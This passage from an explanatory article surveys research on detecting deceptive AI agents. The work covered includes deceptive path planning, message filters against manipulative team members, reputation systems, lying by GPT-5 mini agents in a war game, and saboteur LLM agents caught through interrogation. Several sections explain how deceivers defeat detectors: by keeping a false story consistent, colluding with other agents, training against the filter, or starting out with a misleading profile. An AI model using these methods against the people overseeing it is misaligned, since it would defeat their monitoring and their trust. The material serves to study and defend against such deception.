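When the agent is fewer than three steps from A, A is always the more probable goal. With several decoys, the radius is the smallest of the values they give. An agent could deceive the detector for longer by circling B, but A would still become the more probable goal over the last three steps.

The detour therefore gets the deceiver no closer to A while its goal is hidden. Its four extra steps instead make the detector confident in the wrong goal. This is worthwhile if the detector will send its only guard to B, but the direct route is enough if the deceiver only needs to keep the detector from knowing its goal.

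Masters and Sardina tested such routes on 50 generated problems, each with three decoys on a map from a video game. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Routes that headed straight for a decoy before turning to the true goal averaged 375.2, or 74% longer. A search that excluded every square where the true goal would stand out produced routes averaging 248.7, only 15% longer than the shortest. With both kinds of deceptive route, the true goal was not the most probable one at any checkpoint before the radius in any of the 50 problems.

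The ordinary shortest routes also did so in 78% of problems a tenth of the way to the radius, and in 12% just before it, although nobody was trying to deceive on those routes. This measure counts a route as deceptive whenever the detector can't yet single out the true goal, so it treats the detector's ignorance as deception, regardless of intention. Simulating B fits the definition of deception used here much better than hiding A does, because it gives the detector a false belief rather than leaving it unsure.

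Masters and Sardina also assume a naive detector, one that doesn't expect deception. They consider this reasonable for a first encounter, but expect a detector that meets the same agent repeatedly to adapt. Most of this research is about routes, but *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extends it to other kinds of planning problem.

### Discounting inefficient behaviour

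A detector that expects deception can look for wasteful actions. If a cook can make only fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, peeling potatoes is sensible for the boiled potatoes and wasteful for the other two dishes, while heating the oven is wasteful for all three. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) argue that a detector should become less confident when behaviour is inefficient for every goal.

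They found that the original formula of Ramírez and Geffner does the reverse. In one example with three goals, an agent heads efficiently towards one goal and then walks in circles. With *β* at 0.1, the formula gives that goal a probability of 42% at first and 48% by the agent's tenth visit to the same square. The formula uses a curve that flattens out when the extra cost is small, which understates the lead of an efficient goal. Circling adds the same extra cost to every goal, which moves them all off the flat part of the curve and widens the lead. The exponential formula given above avoids this, but its probabilities merely stay constant while the agent circles.

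To make confidence fall, Masters and Sardina measure how efficient the agent's behaviour is under the most favourable interpretation:

*R* = the largest value of *c*(*g*) / *c*(*g*, *o*) over all goals

*R* is 1 if the agent is on an optimal route to at least one goal, and it falls as the agent's wasted actions accumulate. The detector sets *β* to *R* raised to the power *γ*, where *γ* controls how quickly confidence drops. With *γ* = 2, the probability of the circling agent's apparent goal falls from 98% to 34% by the tenth visit, almost an even split among the three goals.

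In another example, the agent zigzags. The original formula with *β* = 1 gives one goal a probability of 98% and, a few squares later, another goal more than 99%. The adjusted formula gives them 63% and 60% at the same points, and by the end it gives the three goals 36%, 35% and 29%. Both examples use hand-drawn paths, so they show how the formula behaves but not how often it would help against real deceivers.

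On the grid, the discount comes too late to correct the detector's false belief. When the agent reaches (3,5), it is on a perfectly efficient route to B, so *R* is 1 and the detector is still 98% sure of the wrong goal. The route looks wasteful only after the agent turns away from B. At (5,4), even on the best interpretation, its route takes 13 steps instead of nine, so *R* is 0.69 and *β* is 0.48. The discount then weakens the detector's belief in the true goal, giving A 72% instead of 88%. Masters and Sardina leave open how a detector should regain confidence once an agent is back on an efficient route.

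The adjusted formula also never changes how it ranks the goals, but it can serve as an alarm. Masters and Sardina suggest that low confidence could flag possible deception, and that a low *R* could prompt closer surveillance the next time the agent appears.

A detector can also protect itself by keeping several possible goals under consideration. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes how some recognition systems save time by discarding a goal once the agent strays too far from the best route to it. A system that discarded A when the agent reached (3,5) could no longer identify A as the real goal. The radius shows how long a detector can wait. If it needs only two steps' notice to protect A, it can ignore everything the agent does further away, provided its map is right.

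### Innocent reasons for a detour

The detector's map may well be wrong. Suppose it is missing a wall in column 4 that runs from the bottom edge of the grid up to row 4. The 13-step detour in the table is then a shortest route to A. An honest agent would walk exactly as the deceiver did, and the detector would wrongly give B a 98% probability at (3,5). If the wall were on its map, the detector would count no extra steps for either goal at that point and would stay at 50:50.

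*R* can't separate these cases. Masters and Sardina list deception, genuine irrationality and an unexpected set of costs as possible reasons for inefficient behaviour. To choose between them, the detector needs other evidence, such as whether agents with nothing to hide make the same detour, or whether this agent still makes it when it believes nobody is watching. Even then, the agent may have an innocent reason for wasting effort. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* cites experiments in which people often recognised the goal of a far from optimal movement quickly, and took longer over optimal ones.

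If an agent's inefficiency is habitual, a detector can learn it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026; unrelated to the Avalon agent of the same name) describes someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although the route that starts east is just as short. When this person sets off east, a detector that compares only route lengths can't determine whether the destination is the grocery or the workplace. A detector trained on the person's earlier walks will rate the workplace as more likely.

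GRAIL learns from examples how an agent behaves when pursuing each goal, then picks the goal whose learned behaviour best matches the agent's new actions. One test used a small grid, where the agent made needless turns before every move, and compared GRAIL with a method that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.57 for the comparison method. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, it did slightly worse than the comparison method, at 0.80 against 0.83. In a separate test with agents that preferred particular routes, GRAIL was nearly perfect and the comparison method was close to chance.

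None of these agents was trying to hide its goal, and each training example was labeled with the agent's true goal. A deceiver is unlikely to supply such examples honestly. It could even make a habit of walking to the grocery through the park to exploit the detector's expectations later.

People also have to infer concealed goals from actions. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to watch videos of simulated agents and press a button if they became suspicious. The agents were warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might sabotage a scanner, and vehicles that might bring together the ingredients of an explosive.

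| Behaviour | Share flagged as suspicious | Average steps before the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient route to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 |
| Efficient route to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 |
| Loitering near a dangerous goal | 87% | 22.3 |
| Keeping a safe and a dangerous goal equally likely | 85% | 23.9 |
| Approaching a dangerous goal with random diversions | 88% | 30.2 |

Concealment delayed suspicion but rarely prevented it. This would be expected from the radius, since the agents that hid their goal or made diversions behaved like efficient ones over the last stretch. People flagged these agents an average of about 11 steps from the nearest dangerous goal, closer than the average of about 15 for the efficient dangerous agents.

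The participants had good reason to be suspicious, because four of the five behaviours were dangerous and they knew that some agents might be malicious. If only 5% of agents were dangerous and people flagged dangerous and harmless agents at the same rates as in the study, about one flag in six would be correct. Every harmless agent in the study took an efficient route, so the results don't show whether people can tell an agent that is loitering from one that is lost or clumsy.

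### When concealment costs nothing

No test for waste can detect deception by an agent that takes the direct route through (3,3). *R* stays at 1 until the agent arrives, and the agent behaves as one would expect an honest agent with the same goal to behave.

The agent's choice among equally short routes may offer weak evidence of deception. Of the 84 shortest routes to A, 20 pass through (3,3). An honest agent that picked one at random would therefore pass through that square 24% of the time, while a deceiver maximising its cover would always do so. Seeing the agent there multiplies the odds that it is deceptive rather than honest by about four. Cost-based recognition misses this evidence because it uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their model doesn't account for how many plans have the same cost. Seeing the agent take the same route every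 day wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case, because an honest agent with a fixed habit would do the same. Even if the route suggests that the agent is hiding something, it doesn't help the detector determine whether the goal is A or B, because exactly as many shortest routes to B pass through (3,3).

A detector can learn from repeated encounters with a deceiver. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that existing recognition methods don't consider a detector that has to adapt across such encounters, so it builds one from a neural network for its experiments. The deceiver can adapt too, so past success is only weak evidence of future success for either side.

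A detector that controls the environment can address the problem more directly by changing the layout so that an agent must either reveal its goal earlier or take a longer route to hide it. This is called *goal recognition design*. On the original grid, an agent can take six steps along a shortest route before it has to commit to one goal. Suppose the detector places pillars on (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Both goals are still nine steps away, but the shortest routes now separate at the first step. An agent that first moves right can reach A in nine steps in total but needs 11 to reach B, so the detector is 88% sure of A after that one move.

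A deceiver bound for A can still move up first, which makes the detector assign B a probability of 88%. Masters and Sardina note that a layout that separates the goals early has the drawback of also letting an agent start simulating a false goal early. But the agent must now cross over to A further on, so its journey takes at least 11 steps instead of nine, whereas the deception previously added no extra steps. By the time the agent crosses over at (4,4), it has wasted two steps whichever goal it has.

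## Finding contradictions, and asking questions that expose them

When an agent sends messages, a detector can check what it says as well as how it moves. The detector can compare the agent's statements with its earlier messages, with what other informants say, with the reasoning that would lead an honest agent to the same claim, and with what the agent does afterwards. If the detector is still unsure, it can ask a question. A contradiction means something is wrong, but the cause may be a mistake, a change of plan or a faulty informant, so the detector also needs to know how often honest agents contradict themselves or other informants.

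### A message against earlier messages

To find contradictions, a detector uses a record of an agent's claims and checks whether they could all be true together, given some background facts. Suppose a delivery agent reports that its van left the depot at 9:00, drove 120 kilometres and arrived at 10:00. Each claim is believable by itself. But if the van can't exceed 90 kilometres an hour, the journey took at least 80 minutes, so at least one claim is false. The check doesn't show which one, or whether the agent knew.

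Whether a contradiction is evidence of deception depends on how deceivers lie. Suppose the buyer's agent in the refrigerated-load example asks the supplier's agent twice whether the load stayed cold. At the error and lying rates used there, an honest agent whose errors are independent contradicts itself 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). A deceiver that decides afresh each time whether to lie contradicts itself 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a contradiction is evidence of deception if deceivers lie this way.

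A deceiver that sticks to one story never contradicts itself. If the detector faces only this kind of deceiver, a contradiction shows that the agent is honest, and two matching answers raise the probability of deception from 10% to 11%.

An AI agent can store everything it has said, which makes it easy to keep a false story consistent, so consistency is weak evidence of honesty. Some deception creates no contradiction, such as a seller's true but misleading statement that a van passed its last inspection. An honest agent may also contradict itself because it has learned something new or corrected an error, and a language model can answer the same question differently because it chooses its words partly at random. A detector that penalises every correction also gives honest agents a reason not to correct their mistakes.

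### A message against other informants

A deceiver can keep its own statements consistent, but it may not control what other agents say. *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I* (Johnson and Santos, 2004) considers systems that rely on several expert agents for a diagnosis or a decision. Designers had mostly assumed that all the experts acted in good faith. The paper proposes looking for deception in the correlations between agents, and separates detecting deception from analysing it. *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems* (Santos and Li, 2010) uses such correlations to predict what each agent should conclude.

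Two agents' estimates can be correlated without agreeing. Suppose one agent's estimates of repair costs have always been about 10% higher than another's. If the second agent now estimates $1,000, the detector expects about $1,100 from the first. An estimate of $1,000 from the first agent would be unusual, even though the two would then agree. But an expert who regularly holds a minority view gives no cause for suspicion by holding it again.

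Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, describe how the comparison works:

1. Collect opinions that the agents gave in the past, when none of them was deceiving.
2. For each subject, find the agents whose opinions have gone up and down with the suspect's.
3. Predict the suspect's current opinion from theirs. Li and Santos used GroupLens, a method originally designed to recommend online news articles to readers on the basis of other readers' ratings.
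4. Compare the prediction error with the usual size of such errors, and flag the opinion if the error is unusually large.

Santos and Li reported that the approach was effective in their experiments, including preliminary tests with honest misinformation and with more than one deceiver. It can fail if the past opinions were already deceptive, if the suspect has learned something the others don't know, or if the others are lying too.

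An example with temperature sensors shows how serious this last problem is. Suppose honest sensors each have a standard error of 1 degree. The difference between two honest readings then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 degrees. If one sensor reports 20 degrees and another reports 25, their readings are 5 / 1.41, or about 3.5, standard deviations apart. Honest sensors would differ by at least this much only about once in 2,500 pairs of readings. At least one sensor is probably wrong, but the detector can't tell which.

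A third sensor can show which of the first two is the outlier, but if sensors collude, the outlier may be the honest one. If the third sensor reports 20, the sensor that reported 25 is the outlier. But suppose the true temperature is 20, and the second and third sensors collude to report 25. The honest reading is then 5 degrees below the average of the other two. That gap has a standard deviation of √(1 + ½), or about 1.22 degrees, so the honest sensor is about 4.1 standard deviations out and looks more suspicious than either sensor did when there were only two.

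Bayesian inference can still give the wrong answer if the detector treats the sensors as independent. Suppose it gives each of the three sensors a 10% chance of being deceptive. The prior probability that only the first sensor is deceptive is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the probability that only the other two are is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If the other two are colluding and imitate ordinary measurement noise, the readings fit both explanations equally well, so the detector favours the wrong one by nine to one.

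Now suppose the detector learns that one company owns the second and third sensors, and that there is a 10% chance that the company has tampered with both. Each explanation then has a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the odds are even. Two sensors under one owner's control count as a single informant. (A fault shared by both sensors would have the same effect.)

### Filtering messages in a team

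Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, built a version of this comparison for teams of learning agents, such as drones that share what their cameras see. Each agent sends its neighbours a compressed description of its surroundings. Agents that are close together should see related things, so their messages should be related too. The filter learns from honest messages how strong this relationship is for agents at different positions. It then considers three explanations for each message:

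- The message is true, and fits the other messages as its sender's position would lead one to expect.
- The message is a plausible lie. It describes a scene that the agent could have encountered, but one unrelated to its actual surroundings.
- The message is an implausible lie, which describes a scene unlike those that honest agents normally see.

The receiving agent uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that each neighbour is truthful, and gives the neighbour's message that much weight.

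In the main test, six agents each saw a small patch of an image and had to decide whether the image showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent could be faulty or manipulative. Mitchell and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler one that judged each message separately.

| Sixth agent | Accuracy with no filter | Judging messages separately | Comparing messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75.0% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
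| Faulty | 74.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Manipulative, unaware of any filter | 50.2% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| Manipulative, but keeps its messages looking normal | 54.9% | 54.0% | 73.5% |
| Manipulative, trained to beat the comparison | – | – | 63.5% |

With no filter, a single manipulator reduced the team to guessing. Judging each message separately stopped a careless manipulator, whose messages looked strange. It did not help against a manipulator whose messages looked normal, but comparing messages with each other helped a lot.

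The filter has to assume a maximum number of deceptive agents. Mitchell and colleagues varied this number in teams of eight, using manipulators that kept their messages looking normal:

| Actual number of manipulators | Accuracy if the filter allows for 1 | If it allows for 2 | If it allows for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

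Accuracy collapses when there are more manipulators than the filter allows for, much as it does for the detector when two sensors collude. Allowing for too many lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points here, so it seems sensible to err on the high side. But if half the informants may be colluding, comparing their messages can't show which half is honest.

The filter also gives low weight to a faulty agent, so it detects unreliable messages rather than deception. This is fine if a team only wants to ignore bad information, but the team needs further evidence to know whether a member is working against it.

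Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every manipulator without also rejecting honest messages, because a capable manipulator can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They therefore argue that a filter should be judged by how much harm the best undetected attack can do. In a second experiment, six agents tried to visit every part of a map as quickly as possible. By the 58th step, a fully cooperative team had covered about 71% of the area. With one manipulative agent and no filter, the team covered 45%, about the same as a team that didn't communicate. The filter raised coverage to 65%, or to 57% if the manipulator had trained against it.

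A simpler defence is to take the median of all messages, which limits the influence of extreme ones. But the median also discards much of the information from honest agents. A fully cooperative team that used it covered only 51% of the area.

### A message against the agent's reasoning

A detector can also consider how an agent reached its claims. Li and Santos argue that an honest agent reasons from evidence to a conclusion, while a deceiver starts with the conclusion and adjusts other claims to support it. These adjustments should leave a pattern that random mistakes would not.

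Li and Santos tested the idea on a simulated plaintiff from a Hong Kong television drama, who falsely accuses a man of rape. They represented her beliefs about 16 claims with a Bayesian network, which links claims by conditional probabilities. They produced her honest account by entering the undisputed facts and calculating what she would believe about the rest. For her deceptive account, they also entered the accusation as though it were a fact, which shifted her beliefs about the other claims to fit it. They then compared her with 29 honest agents, 19 with slightly altered versions of her beliefs and 10 with slightly altered versions of a genuine victim's beliefs.

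The first check used the correlation method described above to test whether each claim was out of character. Of the nine claims the plaintiff had changed, eight were more than three standard deviations from what her history predicted. The three unchanged claims that Li and Santos scored were all within half a standard deviation.

They also compared her account with those of honest agents who had reached the same conclusion. The two claims that stood out most were ones she had *not* changed. One was that the man was new to the club where the party took place, which undermined her accusation that he had drugged her, because a newcomer was unlikely to be able to get drugs there. Deceivers may overlook details like this because they don't realise how they bear on the story. However, the evidence was weak, at no more than 1.6 standard deviations.

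In her account, the claims that were most out of character tended to fit best with honest accounts of the same conclusion. The correlation between deviating from her usual character and deviating from the honest accounts was −0.52. When Li and Santos added random errors to an account instead of a deliberate lie, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.98.

Finally, they checked whether the out-of-character claims helped support the conclusion by predicting what each claim would have to be, given the conclusion and the undisputed facts. Six of seven claims matched these predictions in the deceptive account, compared with none of three in a typical account with random errors.

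These results demonstrate the method more than they test it. They come from one fictional deceiver. Li and Santos generated her account by assuming that deceivers reason backwards from a conclusion, then looked for that same pattern. The detector also had 19 agents who thought almost exactly as she did. A real detector would first have to extract the claims from ordinary language, then find agents with similar beliefs.

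Deception is also easier to distinguish from random errors than from systematic ones, and many honest mistakes are systematic. Someone who sincerely believes a false accusation will interpret other events in light of it, and those interpretations will support the accusation just as a deceiver's claims would. Li and Santos note that reasoning from a supposition can look exactly like reasoning from a belief. If a claim comes with a formal proof, other agents can check the proof directly, but an invalid proof may still be an honest mistake.

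### A message against later events

Some messages are about things the detector will later see for itself. It can then compare what an agent said with what happened, and use the result to decide how much to trust that agent next time.

Reputation systems look for contradictions in testimony. An agent considering a seller asks other agents, called witnesses, about their dealings with that seller. A witness may lie to help or harm the seller. In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2003) consider witnesses that reverse their ratings, reporting 0.9 as 0.1, and others that exaggerate them upwards or downwards.

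In their method, the agent gives every witness a weight of 1 at first. It combines the weighted testimonies, deals with the seller, and forms its own rating. It then lowers each witness's weight according to how far the testimony was from that rating. In a simple version of the rule,

*w*′ = *w* (1 − |*p* − *ρ*| / 2)

where *w* is the old weight, *w*′ the new one, *p* the probability that the witness gave to the seller being trustworthy, and *ρ* the agent's own rating. A witness that said 0.1 about a seller that turned out to deserve 0.9 has its weight cut from 1 to 0.6. A witness that said 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.95.

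Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, of which 10 reversed their ratings, 10 exaggerated upwards and 10 exaggerated downwards. After 5,000 rounds, the average weight of the witnesses that reversed their ratings had fallen to about 0.2, while honest witnesses had kept almost all of theirs. The average error in predicted ratings fell from about 0.3 at the start to below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds.

Small exaggerations are harder to distinguish from honest differences. In most of Yu and Singh's tests, an exaggerating witness would report a true rating of 0.5 as 0.55. If the agent's own rating is 0.5, the witness loses 2.5% of its weight. An honest witness would lose the same amount if the seller had treated it slightly better than it treated the agent. A consistent exaggerator's losses add up over many rounds, but the method measures unreliability and can't show that a witness intended to mislead.

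For simplicity, Yu and Singh assume that witnesses behave consistently. They expect the method to work on witnesses that lie only some of the time, since those witnesses' weights would also fall. But a witness could give accurate ratings for years and then lie about one expensive purchase, and its weight would fall only after the damage. Because witnesses start with a weight of 1, one that has ruined its reputation can also regain full trust by returning under a new name.

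A detector can also compare what agents say they plan to do with what they then do. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, made this comparison in a game played by 20 agents, all running on the language model GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and armed forces, drew on a shared environment, and could attack their neighbours. Each turn, an agent could declare whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn. In some games, the instructions allowed agents to lie.

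Bhandary and colleagues matched about 18,700 declarations with the actions that followed. They counted 44% as lies when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% when they did. The lies fell into three groups (the figures for bluffs follow by subtraction):

| Type | Declared | Done | Share without permission | Share with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack | No attack | About 26% | About 30% |
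| Diversion | Attack on one agent | Attack on another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | No attack | Attack | 2% or less | 2% or less |

Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between what an agent declares and what it does as a lie, so their figure of 44% may overstate how often the agents deceived each other. An agent that announces an attack and then sees its target double its forces has a good reason to call the attack off. A declaration is deceptive only if the agent intended something else when it made it. The agents probably didn't forget their declarations, since each saw its own previous one, but honest changes of plan could explain many of the mismatches. Researchers could test this by having agents record a private plan with each declaration, or by counting only the turns in which nothing relevant had changed.

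The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of intent. Permission to lie gives an honest agent no new reason to change its plans, so at least some of the additional mismatches were probably deliberate. But permission may also have changed how the games unfolded, which would affect how often agents changed their plans.

Even if the whole rise reflects deliberate lying, one broken declaration is only weak evidence that an agent has permission to lie. Its likelihood ratio is 0.65 / 0.44, or about 1.5, so it raises a probability of 50% to only 60%. If the declarations were independent, a detector would typically need about 33 declarations to reach 95% confidence, and the games lasted at most 40 turns. A diversion is stronger evidence than a bluff, because permission doubled the share of diversions but hardly changed the share of bluffs.

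In some games, agents could see how often each neighbour's declarations had matched its actions. This made backstabbing rarer but barely changed the overall rate of mismatches.

### Choosing a question

A detector that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for a contradiction. It should choose a question that honest and deceptive agents would answer differently. For each possible answer *a* to a question, the detector estimates how probable the answer is from each type of agent, and computes

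*D* = ½ Σ |P(*a* | honest) − P(*a* | deceptive)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. *D* is 0 if both types answer in the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. It equals the largest difference between detection rate and false alarm rate that the detector can achieve by flagging certain answers.

Suppose a buyer's agent suspects that a supplier's agent is concealing a refrigeration failure. The buyer has its own temperature reading from noon, which it hasn't disclosed. It estimates how each type of agent would answer three questions:

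| Question | Suspicious answer | Probability if honest | Probability if deceptive | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you deceiving me? | "Yes" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Did the load stay cold? | "Yes" | 90% | 98% | 0.08 |
| What was the temperature at noon? | A figure that conflicts with the buyer's reading | 5% | 60% | 0.55 |

If the buyer starts with a 10% probability of deception, hearing that the load stayed cold raises it only to 11%. A conflicting figure for noon raises it to 57%, and a matching figure lowers it to 4%.

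The third question works because the deceiver has to invent a detail without knowing what the buyer can check. If the supplier's agent knew about the noon reading, it could report that temperature truthfully and lie about the rest of the day. Both types would then give the same answer, and *D* would fall to zero. A detector should therefore get an answer before revealing its evidence.

The detector can ask any question, even one unrelated to the load, if lying agents tend to answer it differently from truthful ones. But it needs earlier examples of both kinds of agent to estimate the difference, and a difference found in one agent may not exist in another.

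Follow-up questions can draw out the consequences of an answer. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) includes a method in which one side temporarily accepts the other side's claims to see what follows from them. In a fictional example, a prosecutor asks Mr Corleone about $20 million that has appeared in his bank account. He replies that he inherited it from his aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor supposes this is true, then points out that, according to the records, Mary Corleone died three years ago. Mr Corleone says he meant a different relative, Mary Rossi. The prosecutor accepts this for the sake of argument too, then replies that there is no official record of her.

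Each answer commits Mr Corleone to another claim the prosecutor can check. But questioning can also help a deceiver. When the prosecutor produced the death record, Mr Corleone learned which part of his story needed repair. A man who really had two relatives called Mary would have made the same correction, so the missing record is stronger evidence against him than the change of story, if the records are reasonably complete.

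### Interrogating language-model agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, combined monitoring and questioning to find saboteurs in teams of language-model agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini. One member of each team had secret instructions to undermine the work while seeming helpful, using one of four strategies:

- arguing for an inferior but defensible solution
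- shifting the team's attention to a different problem
- presenting invented facts as common knowledge
- slowing the team down with unnecessary detail

When all members had equal status, sabotage by shifting the problem reduced a team's success rate on programming tasks from 84% to 51%. Sabotage by delay hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions but increased the amount of text the team processed by about two thirds.

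The detection system, AgentXposed, has no access to the agents' instructions and works in three stages:

1. It builds a profile of each agent from its role and early messages. A language model scores the agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, one of which is honesty and humility.
2. It updates the scores as the team works. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, questioning begins.
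3. It asks each team member a series of questions, adapting them to the previous answers. The approach borrows from the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. AgentXposed identifies the saboteur by how far each agent's scores have moved.

Xie and colleagues tested the system on conversations about multiple-choice exam questions. The ranges below cover three ways of organising the team:

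| Strategy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | 81–84% | 74–78% |
| Different problem | 77–79% | 66–70% |
| Invented facts | 77–79% | 66–68% |
| Delay | 75–78% | 56–64% |

Delay was the hardest strategy to detect, perhaps because a saboteur that only wastes time doesn't have to say anything false. Agents that didn't try to hide their sabotage were much easier to detect. In teams with a central coordinator, the F1 score for detecting them was above 0.89, compared with 0.67 to 0.78 for the four hidden strategies.

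Precision would be lower in most real teams, where saboteurs are presumably much rarer. The best result, for inferior solutions, is consistent with catching 62 of 80 saboteurs and wrongly flagging 12 honest agents. If each team had three members, there were 160 honest agents, and the false alarm rate was 7.5%. At that rate, if 5% of agents were saboteurs, about 35% of flags would be correct.

False alarms can also do harm. Removing the flagged agent improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings where the saboteur promoted worse solutions. But it lowered performance on programming tasks, possibly because the team had lost a member. Reminding the flagged agent of its proper role, rather than removing it, improved results there by 2 to 4 points.

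Xie and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so their experiments don't show how much the questioning contributed. They did compare sets of personality traits, and the set that includes honesty and humility gave the best results. This suggests that the choice of traits used in scoring matters, but it doesn't show that questioning agents reveals more than reading their ordinary messages.

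Measuring change can also make an honest agent look like a saboteur. An honest agent may change its answers under pressure, particularly if its training rewarded agreeing with users, and its scores may then move as much as a saboteur's. A saboteur that behaves the same way from its first message can avoid suspicion, because its later behaviour matches the misleading profile AgentXposed started with.

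## How the detector's model of the other agent limits it

A detector that compares possible types of agent can identify only the types on its list. If the true type is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, so they shift to whichever listed type predicts the behaviour least badly. More evidence can then make the detector more confident in a false conclusion.

In the refrigerated-load example, the buyer's agent considers only two types of supplier: an honest one, whose reports are false 5% of the time, and a deceptive one, whose reports are false 80% of the time when lying benefits it. But the supplier might actually lie in three reports out of ten.

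| Reports checked | False reports | Probability of deception | Chance of at least this many false reports from an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | – |
| 10 | 3 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.06% | 0.03% |

An honest supplier would almost never get six of 20 reports wrong. But the listed deceptive type tells the truth only 20% of the time, so the 14 true reports are stronger evidence against that type than the six false ones are against the honest type. Bayes' rule compares the types with each other and doesn't measure whether any of them fits the supplier well. The buyer's agent would make the same mistake about any supplier that lies less than about 36% of the time.

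A designer who anticipates agents that lie only occasionally can add them to the types of agent the detector considers. Deception is harder to detect when the deceiver knows how the detector reasons and plans its behaviour accordingly.

### Agents that model each other

The standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it gives each possible state a probability and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then chooses actions by their expected long-run reward. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this model to settings with several agents. In their *interactive POMDP*, the unknown state includes the other agent's type, which includes that agent's beliefs, and these may be about the first agent.

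Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, use this framework to study deception between agents that reason to different depths. The levels work as follows:

- A level −1 agent only reacts. It follows a rule based on its own goals and what has happened so far, and treats the other agent's actions as part of the environment.
- A level 0 agent assumes that the other agent is at level −1. It infers the other agent's goals from its actions, but doesn't consider what the other agent might believe about it.
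- A level 1 agent assumes that the other agent is at level 0. It infers the other agent's beliefs as well as its goals, and can predict how its own actions will change those beliefs.
- A level *k* agent assumes that the other agent is at level *k* − 1.

(This numbering starts one lower than the one used earlier for the van buyer, so level 0 here corresponds to level one there.)

Unlike a level 0 agent, a level 1 agent can weigh an action's immediate reward against how the action will change the other agent's beliefs, and therefore its later actions. It may accept a loss now to create a belief that it can exploit in later rounds.

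An agent can't correctly represent another agent that reasons more deeply than it does. Suppose a level 0 receiver tries to add a level 1 sender to its list of types. The sender contains a simulation of the receiver. To stay accurate, that simulation must now include the receiver's new list, which includes the sender, which contains a simulation of the receiver, and so on without end. A finite model has to stop this nesting at some level. Alon and colleagues note that an agent without this limit would have escaped the paradox of self-reference, and that the limit appears in every recursive model of this kind.

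### Four conditions for a deceptive policy

Alon and colleagues set four conditions for calling a policy deceptive:

1. It pays. The deceiver expects at least as much reward from this policy as from any other.
2. It installs a false belief. For some period, the victim considers a wrong type at least as probable as the deceiver's true type.
3. The false belief changes what the victim does. The victim chooses a worse action than it would have chosen if it could see through the deception.
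4. The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, which keeps the victim from recognising the deception.

A deceiver may give its victim a false belief about the deceiver's goals, as when an enemy poses as a friend. If the victim also models the deceiver's beliefs, the deceiver may mislead it about those too. For example, the enemy can also pretend to think that the victim is a friend.

The third condition is hard to check because the victim can't work out what it would have done with deeper reasoning. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate the harm by subtracting the reward the victim expected from the reward it received. A negative result suggests deception, although bad luck can also produce one.

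These conditions are narrower than the definition of deception used so far. In the war game described earlier, the target already knows the weak signaller's strategy, and deeper reasoning wouldn't change its decision to hold back. Ward and colleagues count this as deception, but it doesn't meet the third and fourth conditions. Reasoning more deeply than the target is therefore one way to deceive it, but not the only way.

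### An undefended receiver

Alon and colleagues use a repeated *ultimatum game* to demonstrate the problem. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver reasons at level 0 and considers three types of level −1 sender. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. The other two types are self-interested. One benefits only if it keeps more than 10% of the money, and the other only if it keeps more than 50%. Both tend to start with low offers and raise them when the receiver rejects them.

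The receiver does well against these simple senders. It quickly identifies the sender's type from the opening offers. If the sender is self-interested, the receiver rejects offers until the sender won't go any higher. If the sender is random, rejecting an offer has no effect on later ones, so the receiver accepts everything.

A level 1 sender can simulate this reasoning, and it would clearly benefit if the receiver took it for a random sender. It therefore opens with a high offer. Suppose that it offers 50%, and that the receiver initially considers a random sender and a self-interested sender equally likely. A random sender makes this offer with probability 1/11, or about 9.1%. If a self-interested sender would make it 1% of the time, the probability that the sender is random becomes

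(0.5 × 0.091) / (0.5 × 0.091 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.90

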